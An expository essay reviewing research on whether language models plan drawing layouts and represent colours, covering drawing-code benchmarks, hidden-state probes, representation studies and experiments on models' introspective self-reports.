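In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested drawing more systematically by having versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write code in four programming languages for shapes, objects and whole scenes. The models managed many scenes with several objects but had trouble with textures, precise shapes and even digits. The models were much worse at recognising drawings. Given the code of a drawing made by a person and five possible descriptions, GPT-4 chose correctly for 23% of objects and 21% of scenes, compared with 20% for guessing.

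The drawings were useful as training data. A vision network trained only on mixtures of about 80,000 drawings reached 27% accuracy in nearest-neighbour classification of photographs, compared with 4% for an untrained network and 57% for one trained on real photographs.

Sharma and colleagues also repeatedly told the models that their code did not represent the concept accurately and asked for something better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. This worked better than picking the best of 20 separate attempts, even though the model never saw a picture. A model may therefore be able to draw better than its first attempt suggests.

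### Copying a layout into code

Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, tried to separate having a layout from being able to write it down. They tested eight text-only models with 8 to 34 billion parameters. Each model writes a short Python program that paints a canvas of 24 by 24 cells using six commands: `fill` colours the whole canvas, `set_pixel` colours one cell, and `rect`, `circle`, `line` and `poly` draw shapes. A house under a sun might look like this:

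```
canvas.fill('sky_blue')
canvas.circle(4, 20, 2, 'yellow')
canvas.rect(12, 6, 9, 12, 'brown')
canvas.poly([(12, 5), (5, 12), (12, 18)], 'red')
```

The third line draws a brown rectangle nine rows tall and twelve columns wide, with its top left corner at row 12 and column 6. Nedungadi and colleagues invented these commands because models are trained on a lot of SVG code and might reproduce familiar SVG drawings.

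In the translation task, the prompt gives the position, size and colour of every shape but never says what the picture shows. It might ask for a red circle of radius 10 centred at row 12 and column 12, but not for a red sun. The score compares the area of each requested part, Rᵢ, with the area the model drew for it, Gᵢ, and averages over the n parts:

score = (1/n) · Σ |Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / |Rᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|

Each part's score is the area shared by the drawn shape and its target, divided by the total area they cover. If a model draws a 10 by 10 square two columns too far to the right, the shared area is 80 cells and the total is 120, which gives 0.67. If the picture's only other part is drawn perfectly, the picture scores the average of the two, 0.83.

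All eight models had a median score of 1.0, and their mean scores ranged from 0.929 to 0.995. Shapes placed at random scored 0.072. The 145 test pictures were easier because they came from drawings that models had already produced successfully, but in a pilot, two models scored just as high on 100 harder pictures with up to 16 parts. The models did worse on a few hand-drawn icons with unfilled outlines, which the instructions had not explained how to draw.

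The score ignores colour. When Nedungadi and colleagues also required the right colour in the pilot, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's mean score fell only from 0.995 to 0.962.

These results show that the models can use the commands. They show less about whether a model could express a layout of its own, because the prompt contains the numbers and the model only has to copy them into the right places. A model with a rough sense that the roof sits on top of the walls still has to turn this into coordinates. Nedungadi and colleagues acknowledge that the task can't distinguish a model that has no layout from one that has a layout but can't convert it into coordinates.

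### Making up a layout

In the layout task, the model has to choose the positions itself. The 150 prompts fall into three equal groups: simple shapes and patterns, recognisable things such as a cat or a traffic light, and compositions of several elements. Each model drew every prompt eleven times. Two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, scored the pictures from 0 to 5 on shapes, colours, spatial relations, completeness and overall match to the prompt.

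| Model | Translation, mean | Layout, first judge | Layout, second judge | Gain from SVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | 4.33 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | 4.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 0.26 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | 3.74 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | 3.32 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | 3.12 | 0.51 |
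| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | 2.87 | 0.76 |

Models that translated almost equally well differed widely in layout. CodeLlama 34B scored 0.984 for translation, close to GLM-4 32B's 0.993, but the first judge gave it only half of GLM-4 32B's score for layout. On average, the models scored higher on compositions (2.69) than on recognisable things (2.45), probably because things such as cats need finer detail than a 24 by 24 grid allows.

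Every model scored higher on colour accuracy than on the other four dimensions. Under the first judge, colour accuracy averaged 3.11, while the others averaged between 2.72 and 2.76. Many prompts name the colours, as in a yellow diamond or a teal hexagon, so a model can often get them right by copying a word into a command. A picture with no recognisable shape may also earn some marks for colour. CodeLlama 34B painted the canvas almost uniformly in 12 to 27% of its attempts, depending on the group of prompts. It scored 2.19 for colour and at most 1.70 on any other dimension.

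The judges ranked the eight models in the same order, but they often disagreed about single pictures. Their scores for the same picture correlated at only 0.43 to 0.54, and the second judge scored 0.9 points higher on average. Two people also compared 350 pairs of pictures and gave the same answer for 70.6%, which is only moderate agreement. When both people preferred the same picture and the first judge also had a preference, that judge agreed with them in 61 of 74 cases. The second judge did so in 46 of 60.

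Other studies also suggest that such judges are better at ranking models than at scoring single pictures. *SVG-Score* (Cipriano, Zini and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' scores with human ratings of how well SVG pictures matched their captions. InternVL3-8B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings. Another small judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, reacted to wrong colours, numbers and positions in colour pictures, but often missed wrong numbers and positions in black-and-white ones.

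In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) criticise *Autoregressive Mosaics* for not calibrating its judges against complete human rankings. They had ten people with art backgrounds rank 1,200 pieces of pixel art by twelve models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the judges they tried, agreed with the consensus on individual tasks less than any of the ten people did, but its ranking of the twelve models had a correlation of 0.958 with the human ranking. The order of models in the table is therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores.

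### The effect of the drawing medium

Nedungadi and colleagues repeated the layout task with SVG in place of the six commands. SVG pictures are normally sharper, so the team rendered them at 24 by 24 cells before the first judge scored them. SVG raised the average score by 0.37 points. Every model improved, though the two Qwen models' gains were small enough to be chance. Without the reduction in resolution, the average gain was 0.49 points.

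The weaker models gained most from switching to SVG. GLM-4 32B led CodeLlama 34B by 1.82 points with the six commands, and SVG reduced that lead by about a third (0.6 points). Part of this gap therefore comes from the medium rather than from the models' ability to compose a picture, even though both had passed the translation task.

Nedungadi and colleagues think that SVG helps because models were trained on so much of it. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much SVG each model was trained on, and SVG differs from the six commands in other ways. It has ellipses, curves and repeating patterns, which the six commands lack. It also puts the horizontal coordinate first, as most drawing tools do, whereas the six commands start with the row. The translation prompts also list the row first, so a model could copy the numbers in order. In the layout task, it has to choose the numbers itself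 and put them in the unusual order. Adding ellipses to the six commands, or swapping the order of their coordinates, would show how much these differences matter.

Drawing cell by cell seems to be harder still. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, 2026) describes an earlier art project in which a text-only model wrote a grid of characters and a key that gave each character a colour. Shapes shifted out of place and broke apart, and the pictures became coherent only when the model wrote drawing code instead. The project reports no scores, but the result is consistent with models' difficulty keeping columns aligned in ASCII art.

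Hong and colleagues measured a similar effect in GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model that also takes images. The model either wrote a drawing program, which it could run and revise after seeing the result, or gave every row of pixels in a single answer. On canvases of up to 32 by 32 cells, it scored 81.4 out of 100 with the program and 80.8 without. On canvases larger than 64 by 64, it scored 83.1 with the program and 69.1 without. The program method allowed revision as well as code, so its advantage may not come from code alone. Seeing the picture contributed little, though, since the average score for new pictures fell only from 82.3 to 80.5 when the model could not look at its work.

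### Looking for a plan before the first command

To look for a plan, Nedungadi and colleagues recorded the models' hidden states on 145 of the drawing prompts before the models had written any code. They then trained linear probes on these states to predict where each model would draw.

One prompt can lead to many different drawings, so the probes did not have to predict a particular one. Nedungadi and colleagues divided the canvas into 36 squares, six by six, and worked out how often the model drew in each square over its repeated attempts. If a model put something in the top left square in nine of ten attempts, the target for that square was 0.9. They scored the predictions by the share of variance explained:

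R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the target for a square, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

Part of the layout can be predicted from the prompt alone, since a border, for example, always runs along the edges. A second predictor therefore used only the words in the prompt, giving more weight to rare words. The hidden states predicted the layout better than this text baseline in all eight models, raising R² by 0.130 to 0.205, with an average of 0.164. When the researchers shuffled the prompts, the score dropped to about zero.

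The text baseline is easy to beat, however, because it ignores word order. It treats "a circle above a square" and "a square above a circle" as the same prompt. It also has no information about which words have similar meanings, except what can be learned from the 145 prompts. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model's better encoding of the prompt rather than from a plan for where to draw. A baseline built from the hidden states of a model that understands English but can't draw would help to separate these explanations.

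Nedungadi and colleagues addressed a related question by splitting each layout in two. The shared part is the average layout of the other seven models for the same prompt. The specific part is what remains after subtracting it. If GLM-4 draws in a square in 90% of its attempts and the other models do so in 60% of theirs, the shared part is 0.6 and the specific part is 0.3. They did this for two of the larger models, with the following R² scores:

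| Target | GLM-4 32B, prompt words | GLM-4 32B, hidden states | Gemma 2 27B, prompt words | Gemma 2 27B, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layout | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.085 | 0.306 |
| Shared part | 0.289 | 0.550 | 0.293 | 0.573 |
| Specific part | −0.014 | 0.005 | −0.029 | −0.005 |

Probes trained on a model's hidden states before it draws can accurately predict the part of its layout shared with other models, but can't predict the part specific to that model at all. When the researchers split a model's attempts into two halves, one half predicted the specific part of the other so well that a perfect probe could have scored about 0.9. Each model therefore has stable drawing habits that the probes can't detect in those states. Probes trained on one model's states also predicted the other models' layouts nearly as well as that model's own.

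The states before the first command seem to contain the layout anyone would expect from the prompt, and the rest seems to take shape as the model writes. These states are the same for every attempt at a prompt, so they can't contain the differences between attempts, which come from random choices during writing. But the model's habits recur across attempts, so the states might contain them in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or can't learn from 145 examples.

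Similarity between a model's repeated drawings is poor evidence of a stable plan. Nedungadi and colleagues found that the models with the most consistent layouts were mostly those that chose tokens least randomly (a rank correlation of 0.93).

### Moving a shape in unfinished code

Even a readable plan may play no part in the drawing. Nedungadi and colleagues therefore tested how GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B respond when a shape is in the wrong place. They took 731 of the models' own programs, cut each one after its first drawing command and added the next command back, either unchanged or with new coordinates. For example, they might change

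```
canvas.circle(12, 12, 4, 'red')
```

to

```
canvas.circle(6, 18, 4, 'red')
```

which moves a red circle from the centre to the upper right. The model then continued the program. In the main condition, the shape landed where the original program never drew anything, typically nine cells away.

The clearest result comes from programs in which the added command had completed the picture. GLM-4 32B drew something more in 43.8% of its continuations when the command was unchanged and in 84.6% when the shape was moved. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 2.5% and 41.2%. In another condition, the shape moved only about four cells, and the rate rose by 8 percentage points for GLM-4 and 16 for Gemma.

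The two versions of a program differed only in their digits. A model that decided when to stop from the number or type of commands would have stopped equally often in both. The models must therefore have taken into account where the code had put the shape. In this sense they track the state of the drawing, although they have only the code as input.

The test doesn't show that the models use the layout the probe decoded. Nedungadi and colleagues edited the code, not the hidden states, so the models could have compared the new position directly with the prompt. If the prompt asks for a circle in the centre and the code puts it in a corner, the picture is unfinished whether or not the model had a plan. An off-centre shape may also be more likely to have other shapes around it, in which case general experience with drawing code would be enough to make the model continue.

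The test does not rule out a plan either. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models follow the changing drawing instead of carrying out a layout fixed in advance, but a model with a fixed layout would also keep drawing if a shape were missing. What the model draws next is more informative, because a model that follows a plan should fill the gap. Gemma tended to draw where the shape had been. GLM-4 did not, and in completed pictures it drew there less often than before.

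### What rhymes suggest about drawings

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used a language model's hidden states at the prompt to predict features of its whole response, such as length, and treated this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is just as predictable without planning anything. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes what comes before it. By the same test, a planned roof in a text drawing should affect where the model puts the walls.

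*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can decode information from a model's hidden state even when the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the word that would end the second line. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases, so it was using that state. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. They relied on the last word of the first line, which they could still attend to.

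A drawing model could do the same. The prompt stays available while it writes, so it could use the word "centre" whenever it needs a coordinate and never use the layout that a probe can read. To find out, researchers could take the hidden states from a prompt for a circle at the top left and put them into a run with a prompt for one at the bottom right. They would have to test the swap separately at the position words and at the end of the prompt. If only the swap at the position words moved the circle, the model would be getting the position from the prompt. Nedungadi and colleagues name this kind of edit as a next step.

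Larger models might also give a different result. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate the next word. Of the five model sizes whose internal features they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When the researchers suppressed this model's features for the coming word, it got worse at choosing "an". But even large models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

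Nedungadi and colleagues split the layouts and moved the shapes in only two models, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, and current models are far more capable. Hong and colleagues tested twelve current models, including five that don't take images, on canvases of up to 256 by 256 cells. They scored only the finished pictures, so their study does not show whether these models plan a layout before they draw.

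## What a drawing of a colour reveals about the model

A text-only model asked to draw red in ASCII art has to find a substitute, because typed characters have no hue. It can spell the word in large letters, draw something that is usually red, or add codes that make a screen show the characters in red. Each solution takes some knowledge, but none requires the model to represent red as more similar to orange than to green.

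### The word, the apple and the code

A drawing of red that spells "RED" in large letters shows only that the model knows the shapes of letters, since it could draw "BLUE" or "TAX" the same way.

An apple is more informative, because the model has to connect a colour with an object. A model might produce something like this:

```
    /
 .-' '-.
(       )
 \     /
  '-^-'
```

A viewer who knows that the request was for red will see a red apple or a tomato, but the same drawing will look like a green apple to someone who thinks the request was for green. The model may also have stored "apples are red" as an isolated fact, like the colour associations that GPT-4 reproduced in its ratings.

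The apple may not depend on the word "red". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report that the model Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Such a model might draw an apple in response to many vague requests. Before treating the apple as a sign of red, researchers should also ask for drawings of "something" and "blue", and count how often apples appear.

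Colour codes are the only solution that puts red on the screen. In many text terminals, the sequence `\x1b[31m` turns the characters after it red. A model can memorise this code without learning anything about hue, since the next codes are 32 for green, 33 for yellow and 34 for blue, which is not their order on the colour wheel. Hex codes, which SVG uses, are more useful because researchers can ask for a colour that has no standard code, such as one between brick and mustard, and measure the result in CIELAB. A model could have memorised the hex code for red, but it is less likely to have memorised one for an unnamed colour. As with the neutral mouth in the SVG face, it could still produce that colour by averaging the codes for brick and mustard.

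### From the hidden state to the viewer

Several steps separate the model's hidden state for "red" from a viewer's judgment of the drawing. The model has to choose a subject and then characters that depict it, software has to display those characters, and the viewer has to recognise the result.

A model that represents red well can still choose a poor subject for its drawing. It may default to a subject it often draws, or pick a fire engine, which is much harder to draw than an apple. It can also get the characters wrong. When AI Weirdness asked an early version of ChatGPT for the word "lies" in ASCII art, the model drew letters that clearly read "SIP".

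Display can also garble a drawing. A proportional font pushes the columns out of line, and a program that doesn't support colour codes may print them as stray characters. When AI Weirdness pasted a drawing into Bing's chatbot, the chatbot removed the line breaks and spacing, which left an illegible jumble of underscores and slashes, but it still read the drawing as "BING". Viewers can also misread an intact drawing. In a new chat, ChatGPT read its own "SIP" drawing as "HELLO", and Google's Bard read it as "Google".

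Failures at these steps compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses a suitable subject 90% of the time, it draws the subject well enough 60% of the time, the display works 95% of the time, and viewers recognise a good drawing 80% of the time. The chance that everything works is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 41%. The model would therefore fail about 59% of the time even if it had completely accurate information about which things are red.

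### What an apple is worth as evidence

How much a drawing should change our minds depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Take two imaginary models. One has an inner order of hues, in which red lies near orange. The other has only word associations, such as red with apples and yellow with bananas, and no order among the colours. If we give the first explanation a probability p before the test, and a result has probability a under the first explanation and b under the second, the probability afterwards is

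p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The next table starts from an even prior, p = 50%. All its numbers are invented.

| Result | Probability with a hue order | Probability with associations only | Belief in a hue order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws an apple for red | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Orders unfamiliar colour names correctly | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Orders them wrongly | 30% | 90% | 25% |

Drawings of an apple don't help tell the two models apart, however many there are, because both models draw it equally often. The ordering task does help, because the models perform differently on it. For example, a model could be asked to arrange four unusual colour names from reddest to yellowest, which a random guess would get right one time in 24.

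The 87.5% depends on the assumed success rates and the prior. Static word vectors already contain some colour structure, and a name like "old marigold" contains a clue. If the model with only associations could use such clues to succeed half the time, a correct answer would raise the belief to just 58%. With the original success rates but a prior of 10%, the belief would rise to 44%.

Repeating the test helps if the repetitions are independent. Two independent successes would raise a prior probability of 50% to 98%. But if a model solves one set of names by recognising flowers, it will probably solve a second set of flower names the same way, so the second success adds little.

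### The same picture from different networks

Even many behavioural tests may not determine what happens inside a network. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network for every pixel produces the whole picture. Recording one internal unit's activity at every pixel produces a second picture, which shows what that unit computes.

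The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors picked the ones they liked, and the site generated variations by mutating the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues studied a skull, a butterfly and an apple made this way. They rewrote each evolved network in a standard layered form that performs the same calculation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps, the new network's picture looked the same as the original.

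The internal pictures of the evolved and trained networks differed. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures were a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights. In the evolved networks, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, and changing another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture, and the weights that resized the apple also altered its stem.

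They propose that conventional training tends to produce such "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. A V-shaped curve shows what fracture means. These two formulas draw the same curve when k, a and b are all 1:

y = k·max(0, x) + k·max(0, −x)

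y = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x)

Doubling k makes both arms steeper. Doubling a makes only the right arm steeper, because nothing in the second formula connects the two sides.

The difference can show up when a network later learns something new. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks on a variation of part of a curve or picture, then on the original again, and checked the part left out of training. Networks with a more unified representation preserved that part much better, but only when the variations suited the representation. Changes that were too large broke the representation.

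One objection to the hypothesis is that the trained networks may be orderly in a way that single units don't reveal, just as a rotated colour wheel can look untidy along its axes. Kumar and colleagues looked for this order using principal component analysis and found only slightly tidier patterns. They also moved weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the trained networks' pictures still lost their coherence. They acknowledge that they did not test every possible transformation.

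The comparison also favours the evolved networks because the target pictures were their own outputs, which people had selected over many generations, often for regularities such as symmetry. The trained network was trained on only one skull picture, so it had no other examples from which to learn that skulls are symmetric.

Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns more symmetric. They scored each network by the share of its weights they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognised the object. Three standard weight-removal methods scored zero on all three pictures, while theirs scored above zero on each. Their method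 worked best at a particular network depth for each picture. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead added a second network that rewards regular internal patterns during training. The resulting butterfly looked nearly the same as one trained without the second network, but its internal patterns were more regular.

It is harder to establish whether large language models have fractured representations. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single way of adding, or enough separate ways to cover both cases, and its answers alone don't show which.

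A drawing of a colour is limited evidence of how a model represents that colour, even if the hypothesis isn't true of all models. The skull example shows that two networks can produce identical images and still differ inside. A language model's drawing of an apple is even weaker evidence, because it is only one of countless outputs the model could produce. The model could draw the same apple whether it sorts reds from yellows using a single ordering of hues or separate rules for fruit, paint and hex codes.

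### When a failed picture hides knowledge

A bad picture does not prove that the model lacks the concept. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o's image generator for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb. All three attempts were wrong. One ape had three fingers and two extra thumbs, and another held up two hands that were each missing a finger. When the researchers replaced "ape" with "man", the generator succeeded every time.

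Someone who tested only the ape would have concluded that the model couldn't add a thumb to a hand. Kumar and colleagues see the contrast as a sign of fracture, since the model seems to have a procedure for human hands that it can't apply to apes. Or the model may simply have had far more practice with human hands. Either way, one failed picture doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and a small change to the request can reveal it. With colour, a model that fails to draw a recognisable strawberry may still know that crimson is closer to scarlet than to navy. Changing the medium has a similar effect, as SVG did for layouts.

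### Asking the model about its drawing

If asked why it drew an apple, the model will probably answer that apples are red, but it could give that answer whatever had caused the drawing, as with GPT-4's explanations of its colour counts. ChatGPT drew text that read "SIP" and kept claiming that it read "lies" for as long as the original request was in the conversation, which suggests that its claim was based on the request and not the picture.

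*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not have inferred the report from its own output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, which rules out just producing a word that the state makes likely. An explanation given after the drawing can easily fail the third condition, because the model can infer it from the request and the apple it drew.

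Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, added the vector for a concept to models' hidden states and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In an experiment closer to the question about the apple, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it didn't belong, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the states before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its own output therefore depended on its earlier states, as the second condition requires, but the account was false because Lindsey had written the word.

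Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test in two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. It answered "apple" in 74.8% of its wrong guesses. They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not identify it. Some of the reports may reflect a tendency to say yes, because in one condition Qwen also said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials.

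A model can also deny a state that affects its processing. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an earlier injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of a "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with few additional false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the process in three smaller models that had to identify which of ten words the researchers had altered. One group of attention heads, the units that carry out a layer's attention step, influenced whether the model reported any change, and another helped select the altered word's position. Resetting the first group made the models answer "none" more often, even when the second group still supplied the position. The models averaged 44 to 66% accuracy, compared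 with 10% for guessing among the positions. But Llama-3.1-8B also named a position in 37% of trials with no altered word.

Researchers disagree about what these successes show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that models may explain their own states better than other models can simply because they don't have to translate between two systems of numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It cites a 2025 study by Song and others in which models' judgments of grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore has a second model read the same output as an outside observer. If the observer explains the apple as well as the model that drew it, the explanation is not evidence of privileged access.

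The most direct evidence about colour comes from testing whether models follow rules they state themselves. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) gave five vision-language models line drawings in which colour covered between 0 and 100% of the object. The models stated how much of an object must be red for it to count as red, and also named the object's colour. For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, it set the threshold at 50% and noted that an apple was mostly white, but still called it red. When the drawing had no colour at all, four of the models gave the object's usual colour in 15 to 25% of cases, which Claude Opus 4.6 and people never did.

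GPT-5-mini estimated the coloured area accurately, so poor perception can't explain why it broke its rules. People also departed from the numbers they gave. Those who stated a rule first set the threshold at 60% on average but began using the colour name at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas, though the overestimates of 10 to 20% in the research they cite seem too small to explain the whole gap. People and models differed more clearly on apples, for which the models followed their rules less often than for plain pentagons, while people treated the two shapes alike. A model's explanation that it drew an apple "because apples are red" may be just as wrong about its procedure.

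### Tests that would support a claim about representation

If a model has one order of hues, that order should carry over from one format to another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested this for number and other concepts in 46 vision networks. The study measured how the networks' states changed from two to three in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres, and compared the directions of these changes by their cosine. In every network, the direction was consistent within each kind of picture, but it carried over from one kind to another in only 46.9% of cases. The change from bright to dark carried over in 77.2% of cases, and the change from dry to wet in 18.3%.

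A colour version for a text-only model could compare the change from "red" to "yellow" with the change from `#FF0000` to `#FFFF00` and from "strawberry" to "lemon". If these three changes point in more similar directions than changes between random pairs of words do, the model probably represents them partly in the same way. If each format has its own direction, an apple drawn for red may depend only on the direction for objects.

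To show that the drawing depends on this arrangement, researchers would have to change the arrangement while the model draws. They could first ask for ASCII drawings of many colours, and of "something", to find out which subjects depend on the colour. They would then locate the order of hues with one set of colour names and check it on names that share no words with the first set. Finally, they would run the fruit-naming test with drawings, moving the state for "red" towards "yellow" without changing the request. If the drawing depends on the order, the subjects should change from strawberries to oranges and then to lemons more often than they do after random edits. Viewers who don't know the request should judge the subjects, since someone expecting red can see a vague round shape as an apple.

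The same edit should also change which SVG colours the model chooses and how it answers when asked which of two colours is more similar to a third. If only the colour codes changed, the claim would have to be limited to colour codes. If the model's explanation changed along with the drawing, and an observer reading the same text could not have predicted the new explanation, then the explanation would count as evidence too.
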